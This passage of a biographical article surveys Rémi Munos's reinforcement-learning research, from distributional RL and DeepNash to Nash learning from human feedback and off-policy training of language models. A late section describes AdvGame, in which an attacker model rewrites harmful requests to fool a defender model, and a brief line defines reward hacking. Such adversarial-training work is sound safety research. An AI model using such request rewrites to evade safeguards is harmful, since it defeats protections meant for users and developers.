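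Bellemare, who built the Atari test suite used in these experiments, describes himself on his website as a pioneer of this distributional approach. Others had studied the distribution of long-term reward before. The new step, in Bellemare, Dabney and Munos's *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), was to make it work in a large neural network. If Z(x, a) is the random total reward that follows action a in state x, then

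Z(x, a) has the same distribution as R + γ Z(X′, A′),

where R is the random reward and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. Taking averages on both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation.

Their program, C51, stores each distribution as probabilities on 51 fixed values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. To learn from a step, it takes the predicted distribution at the next state, multiplies every value by γ and adds the reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, the value 2 becomes 2.98, which lies between the grid values 2.8 and 3.2. C51 gives 55% of that value's probability to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which preserves the average. It then trains the network to predict the resulting distribution. It still chooses the action with the highest average.

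On 57 Atari games, with random play counted as 0% and a human tester as 100%, C51 had a median score of 178% and a mean of 701%, compared with 79% and 228% for DQN. C51 beat the human tester on 40 games, and DQN did so on 24. The medians are the better guide because a few games with very high scores inflate the means. C51's median was only six percentage points above that of the strongest comparable program that learned only averages, which scored 172%.

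For a fixed policy, the three researchers proved that each exact update brings the predicted distributions closer to the true ones by a factor of γ. They measured closeness by how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. C51 minimises a different measure, so the program did not quite match the theory. A 2018 successor by Dabney, Mark Rowland, Bellemare and Munos narrowed this gap by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. When the policy improves during learning, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not.

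It was also unclear why a program that acts only on averages should benefit from learning more than averages. Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two approaches behave identically in many simple settings with tables or linear functions, but found differences with neural networks. The most likely explanation is that predicting a distribution forces a network to learn more useful internal features.

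### Dopamine neurons

In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, much like δ above. If they all used the same expectation, they would switch from below-normal to above-normal firing at about the same size of reward.

The distributional theory predicts differences between neurons. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and three predictors learn from it. One that adjusts equally to rewards above and below its prediction settles at 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to rewards above its prediction settles at 7.5, where the upward and downward adjustments balance. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 is then better than two of them predicted and worse than the third predicted. Together, the predictions carry information about the spread of rewards.

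Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this on existing recordings from single neurons in mice. Munos was sixth of the seven authors. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, the researchers found the amount at which its response changed from below to above normal. These reversal points differed between neurons, and did so consistently across two halves of the data. Neurons with higher reversal points also reacted relatively more strongly to good surprises, as the theory requires. The researchers used the neurons' responses to reconstruct a distribution close to that of the actual rewards.

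In another task, cues signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% cue almost as they did to the 90% cue, and others almost as they did to the 10% cue.

Differences between neurons could have other causes, and recordings alone cannot show that the brain uses the information. The match between reversal points and asymmetric reactions is stronger evidence, because variation in sensitivity alone would not produce it. Lowet and colleagues (2025) later supported the theory in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. They found that neurons in the mouse striatum, a main target of dopamine, encode the variance of rewards, and that removing the dopamine input disrupted the encoding of the variance but not of the average.

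Munos continued this line too. ML Anthology lists a 2025 journal article on planning with distributions of reward, written with Dabney, Rowland and others.

### The Paris laboratory

DeepMind opened its first laboratory abroad in Edmonton in 2017. *Strengthening our commitment to Canadian research* (Hassabis, 2017) announced a second Canadian office, in Montreal, that October. On 29 March 2018, the day President Emmanuel Macron presented France's national AI strategy, DeepMind announced a laboratory in Paris headed by Munos.

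According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind opens new AI lab in Paris* (2018), the laboratory would work on several themes, with reinforcement learning as a main focus. Munos argued for Paris because of its universities, engineering schools, public research centres, start-ups and large companies. He wanted the laboratory to collaborate with their researchers and teach students.

Munos explained reinforcement learning by comparing it to a child learning to ride a bicycle. The way the child learns, he said, "isn't by solving differential equations of the system dynamics" but by trying, perhaps falling, getting up and starting again. His own early papers did start from such equations, though the learner still had to estimate the dynamics from experience. The comparison is less apt for the amount of practice, since Atari programs of the period typically trained on 200 million frames per game,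 or about 38 days of continuous play.

Frédérique Vidal, the minister for higher education and research, called the decision evidence of the "excellence and attractiveness" of French AI and promised partnerships with public research. Antoine Petit, head of the national research organisation CNRS, saw it as a tribute to French work and an opportunity for collaboration. Petit had run INRIA, Munos's former employer, until that January. Neither official, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, mentioned that companies also recruit researchers from public institutes, as DeepMind had recruited Munos.

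Google was building a separate team in the city. *Google to open AI research centre in Paris* (2018) reports that the company announced it in January, after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Macron. On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Bousquet (2018) described Google's plans in *Investing in France’s AI Ecosystem*, including a partnership with INRIA, funding for doctoral students and a joint appointment for the computer-vision researcher Cordelia Schmid.

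When the Google centre opened that September, Li's *Google opens French AI research center, bigger offices as Alphabet expands Jigsaw* contrasted DeepMind's fundamental research with Google's work on health and computer vision. The division was less clear in practice, since Bousquet had also promised fundamental research, including reinforcement learning.

Munos is the only member of DeepMind's laboratory named in the launch coverage. Michal Valko, his former colleague in Lille, later joined him there. Olivier Pietquin was not a founding member. He joined DeepMind in 2016, according to Earth Species Project's *Olivier Pietquin*, but in France he was the first person hired by Google Brain, a different research group.

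It is uncertain how long Munos led the laboratory. An undated ActuIA profile describes him as the laboratory's current director, and the page links to articles as recent as November 2022. In February 2024, Google (2024) opened a Paris hub for more than 300 researchers and engineers, including DeepMind teams. Its press release quotes Joëlle Barral as DeepMind's research director for AI and does not mention Munos.

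### BYOL: image features without labels

Value iteration improves an estimate by using another estimate as its target, which is called bootstrapping. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to images. Munos was thirteenth of its 14 authors, and Valko was last.

BYOL makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. One network processes the first version and is trained to predict a second network's output for the other. The second network's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. To predict well, the first network must detect what the two versions have in common, such as the object in the picture, and nobody has to label the photographs.

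Both networks could succeed without learning anything useful by giving the same output for every image. Earlier methods prevented this by also training the network to give different images different outputs. BYOL did not use such comparisons. The idea came from an experiment in which a network learned to predict the outputs of a fixed, random network. A simple classifier recognised 1.4% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, when it used the random network's features, and 18.8% when it used the trained network's features. BYOL repeats this improvement continuously by updating the target network to follow the learning network.

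With a standard network, BYOL reached 74.3% on the same test, against 69.3% for SimCLR, a leading method that compares different images, and about 76.5% for training with labels. A larger network reached 79.6%. The paper did not fully explain why the networks avoid the constant output. Later in 2020, Chen and He showed in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that a similar method avoids this even without the moving average. Meta's DINO image models, which began in 2021, also learn to match slowly moving copies of themselves.

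### DeepNash and the game of Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, in one of more than 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements. The tree search used in Go relies on both players seeing the full position. A predictable bluff also soon stops working, so a natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

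Ordinary learning may circle such an equilibrium forever. Suppose players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 2 points if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and B wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each shows heads 40% of the time. If B shows heads more often than that, A gains by showing more heads. B then gains by switching to tails, A gains by switching to tails too, and B gains by returning to heads, which starts the cycle again.

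Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, stopped the cycling by changing the rewards. Each player loses reward for moving away from its reference policy, and the opponent gains the same amount. This penalty grows with distance, which damps the cycles until learning converges to a single point. That point is the equilibrium of the altered game, which differs slightly from that of the original. The players then adopt it as their new reference policy and learn again. At an equilibrium of the original game, no player gains by moving away from the reference policy, so the penalty vanishes.

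In the coin game, with a penalty weight of 1 and a reference policy of 50% heads for both players, learning first settles with A showing heads 49% of the time and B 39%. Each result then becomes the reference for the next round, and the following rounds settle at 43% and 35%, 39% and 37%, and 38% and 39%. Further rounds approach 40% for both players.

DeepNash combined this procedure with a deep neural network and learned Stratego by playing against itself, without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reported that it won at least 97% of its games against each existing program tested. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against expert players on the Gravon website, won 84% of them and reached the site's all-time top three. Munos was among the last five of the paper's 34 authors, but he had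 been second author on the 2020 paper that supplied the central idea.

The convergence proof assumes exact updates, which a neural network only approximates. Stratego is also too large for anyone to check how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium. DeepNash's results against people show that it was hard to beat, which is a weaker property than being close to an equilibrium. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported a superhuman Stratego program that added search during play. In 2023, Munos again used a penalty for departing from a reference policy, in a method for training language models on human preferences.

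## Human preferences, language models and the move to Meta (2023 to 2026)

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a question is a state and a complete answer is an action. Nobody has a formula that measures how good an answer is, so many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the rewards come from people's judgements.

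### One score for every answer

In standard RLHF, people first compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer y a score r(y). The method assumes that people prefer y to another answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and chess players' Elo ratings work much the same way. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by ln 2, about 0.69, has a two in three chance. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

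Some preferences don't fit this assumption. Suppose one person ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A randomly chosen person then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. No scores can match this, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their preferences are averaged.

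*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in December 2023, proposed treating the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the answer that people prefer. A model that always gives A loses to C two times in three. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so this mixture is the Nash equilibrium.

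The difference from RLHF is sharper when the three groups are slightly unequal. If 35% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B, then B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score when all pairs are compared equally often. Without a penalty, RLHF would always give B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. The equilibrium gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. If the shares were 32%, 32% and 36%, RLHF would switch entirely to C, while the equilibrium would change only slightly, to 28% for A and 36% each for B and C.

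Munos and his co-authors used a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. But it does so only across the population, because each user still gets an answer at random, which may be the one they like least.

Scores also depend on which answers people compared. In the equal circle, if nearly all comparisons involve A, the best-fitting scores put C above A and A above B, each by ln 2. These scores imply that 80% of people prefer C to B, but the true figure is 33%. Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. With enough data, the preference model can represent a circle, and its ideal output for a pair does not depend on how often that pair was compared.

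### How Nash learning works

The method uses a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as Munos and his colleagues had done for Stratego. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here μ is the reference policy, usually the model before this training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, μ) is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over answers drawn from π, and is zero when the two policies are identical. For any positive τ, this game has exactly one equilibrium.

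The algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by repeating three steps. "MD" stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method whose step size here is η.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying π(y)^(1 − ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) for each answer y and rescaling the results to sum to 1.
2. Estimate how often each answer would win against answers drawn from this mixture.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by e^(η × its win rate), and rescale again to get the new policy.

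In the equal circle, suppose the policy gives answer A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, η = 1 and τ = 0.1. The mixture is about 57% A, 21% B and 21% C. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The new policy gives A 57.3% of the time, B 20.1% and C 22.6%. C gains because it beats A, which the policy uses too often. Further rounds bring all three towards a third.

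The convergence proof combines two facts. Mixing with the reference policy reduces the distance to the equilibrium, measured by KL, by a factor of 1 − ητ. The equilibrium policy also gets a payoff of at least one half against any opponent, so the third step can add at most 2η² to that distance. With steps that shrink at the right rate, the distance after T rounds is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This guarantee applies to the latest policy. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. For τ = 0.008 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 12.5, which allows the two policies' probabilities to differ by a typical factor of more than 200,000.

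The theorem also assumes that every answer has its own probability, which can be updated exactly. A language model has too many possible answers for this, so the practical version draws one answer from the current model and one from the mixture. It makes the first answer more likely if the preference model favours it, and less likely otherwise. A separate number β sets the weight of the reference model in the mixture. With β = 0 the model plays against itself, and with β = 1 against the unchanged starting model.

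### The summarisation experiment

Munos and his co-authors tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched the human choice on about 78% of test pairs at its best, and the reward model on about 76%. They then trained several language models for 10,000 steps each and compared them two at a time, using PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries per comparison.

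| Weight β of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (plays the starting model) | 14.8% |

The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The dip at β = 0.25 is too large for sampling error alone to explain, so chance differences between training runs probably contributed. The model with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison. The model with β = 1 beat the starting model 94% of the time but lost badly to the rest, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's weaknesses against that one opponent.

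Munos and colleagues wrote that the experiment was not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models. The judge was a language model, and a larger test with human judges could give a different ranking. The experiment does not establish how often people's preferences between real summaries are circular, the case that most clearly favours Nash learning.

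In a companion paper from 2023, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Munos and others introduced IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation). IPO trains a language model to beat a fixed opponent, using recorded comparisons directly, without a reward model. In 2024, Calandriello, Munos and others found that a version of IPO that keeps generating new answers approximates the Nash equilibrium.

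Researchers later studied how quickly a program can learn such an equilibrium when it must also learn the preferences. Earlier proofs of fast learning relied on a formula specific to the KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended them to any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each answer is described by a list of features, and preferences may be circular. The learned policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Total regret over T rounds grows only as (log T)², provided the available answers vary enough in their features.

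### The move to Meta

Munos moved from Google DeepMind to Meta's FAIR laboratory, probably between mid-2024 and June 2025. The Nash paper, in the July 2024 proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML, lists him at DeepMind in Paris. It notes that two co-authors had since left for the company Cohere, but has no such note for Munos. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) lists him at FAIR in a version dated 25 June 2025.

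He may have joined Meta some months earlier. ML Anthology lists two ICML 2025 papers that he wrote with Meta researchers, including Gabriel Synnaeve and Alessandro Lazaric, his former colleague in Lille. Submissions for the conference closed in January of that year.

His affiliation in late 2026 is unconfirmed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) lists him at FAIR, while *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists him at INRIA. The INRIA listing does not by itself mean that he had left Meta, because the Nash paper gave an INRIA email address for him while he was at DeepMind.

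Of Munos's co-authors, Yunhao Tang most clearly links DeepMind and Meta. ML Anthology lists 25 papers by Tang and Munos between 2020 and 2025, first on reinforcement learning theory and later on language models. Tang was at DeepMind for the Nash paper and then worked at Meta, but had apparently left by June 2025, since the Asymmetric REINFORCE paper describes his contribution as "work done at Meta". Their other 2025 papers include one on training language models when no program can check the answer. Michal Valko, Mark Rowland, Daniele Calandriello and Bilal Piot also worked with Munos on several of the DeepMind papers about human preferences.

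### Learning from old answers

Generating answers takes much of the time in training a language model, and getting a reward can take minutes or hours if it depends on running code or asking a person, so it is useful to learn from answers that an older copy of the model produced. Retrace had weighted old data by how likely the current policy was to act the same way. Asymmetric REINFORCE omits these weights and changes only one number, the baseline.

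REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, compares each answer's reward r with a baseline V. It makes the answer more likely if r is above V and less likely if below. When the answers come from the current model, V affects only the noise in learning, because its effects on different answers cancel on average. When they come from an older policy μ, these effects no longer cancel, and V changes what the model finally learns.

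Suppose the old model gives answer A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Its average reward is 0.5. With V = 0, training settles at 20% A and 80% B, which raises the average to 0.84. If this new policy generates the data for another round, A rises to 24%, and further rounds bring it towards 100%. With V = 0.5, the trained model always answers B. Further rounds leave the reward at 0.8, because A no longer appears in the data.

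Arnal and colleagues proved that this change always happens at the old policy's average reward, Vᵘ. Below it, for a policy with a separate adjustable probability for each answer, training converges to

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − c) / (Vᵘ − V),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average reward of this policy is at least as high as the old one's. At V = Vᵘ, the policy usually collapses onto the single answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V), which favours common answers over rare but better ones. A baseline only slightly below Vᵘ can also eliminate the best answer too early, while a very low one makes learning slow.

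They first checked this on a bandit with 100 arms. The old policy's average reward was about 0.54. As V crossed that value, the number of arms still in use suddenly fell to one, and 40 more rounds of training did not reverse this.

They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the main runs, they updated the copy of the model that generated the answers only every 250 steps. For each problem, the baseline was the average reward of eight answers plus an offset. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with an offset of zero, but training was stable with an offset of −0.1 and rewards of 1 and −1. Losing variety harms a language model more than the bandit because the model has to answer many different questions.

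Asymmetric REINFORCE also learned faster and reached higher accuracy than GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer with the average of its group. The authors cautioned that firm conclusions would need larger tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), an outside study, compared the two methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% against GRPO's 46.4%, scoring higher on four benchmarks and lower on three. It scored 79.2% on MATH500 against GRPO's 70.2%, but only 14.2% on the harder AIME 2025 problems against GRPO's 18.5%.

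*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) offers a simple explanation for the offset's effect. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every answer in the data, good or bad. That is the same as adding a little training to imitate the old model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far.

### Safety training as a game

In December 2025, Paulus and colleagues introduced AdvGame, a method that trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites requests while keeping their original intent, and a defender answers them. The defender should help with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information. AdvGame trains both models at the same time, rather than in turn as earlier methods typically did, so the defender keeps training against new attacks.

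AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender confuses harmful and harmless requests, by helping with a harmful one or deflecting a harmless one. If any bad answer earned a reward, the attacker could win by making the defender write nonsense, which would teach the defender little about safety. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request cannot win against one that keeps it. The attacker and defender have separate weights because a single model that could write attacks would itself be unsafe.

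Another language model picks the better answer from each pair, because such judges compare answers more reliably than they score them. As in Nash learning, penalties keep both models close to their reference versions. In one variant, slowly moving averages of the two models generate the training data, an approximation taken from the Nash paper.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The defender achieved the best results to date on HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, and the Qwen version was at least as useful as the original model. Developers can also use the trained attacker to look for weaknesses in other models. The method depends on its judge, so training will not correct any harm that the judge fails to detect.

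### Learning from written criticism

A model can learn from a reward of 0 or 1 that its answer is wrong, but not why. Song and colleagues studied how to learn from written criticism that is available during training but not afterwards. In their first method, self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. It then learns to give the improved answer to the original question, without the critique.

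The choice of baseline matters in this method too. If the baseline is the average reward of the second attempts, the model learns nothing when all of them are correct. With eight attempts that each succeed 95% of the time, this happens in about two-thirds of cases. Song and colleagues instead used the average reward of the first attempts, so the model keeps learning until its first attempts are also correct. They also found that training worked better without importance weights, because the noise the weights added did more harm than the bias they removed.

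The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to answer the question. The project page compares both methods with ordinary GRPO on first attempts without feedback. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, GRPO solved 37%, self-distillation 80% and feedback modelling 88%. On MATH500, after training on one of two problem sets, GRPO scored 53%, self-distillation 55% and feedback modelling 57%.

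Seeing the critiques could account for part of the advantage, but how the model learns from them also matters. A version of GRPO that received critiques and practised second attempts solved only 35% of the logic puzzles on the first attempt. The content of the critiques matters too, since self-distillation did much worse when they were limited to whether the answer was correct.

### Statements on safety

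Some of the papers Munos co-wrote comment briefly on safety. The impact statement of the Nash paper says that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here", which is standard wording that ICML offered authors that year. The paper also suggests that training directly on preferences might avoid reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what its designers intended.

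The AdvGame paper states more directly that "Safety alignment of LMs is not solved" and that leading models remain far from robust against attackers who adapt to their defences. These statements concern technical problems in current language models and do not give Munos's personal views on the wider risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.
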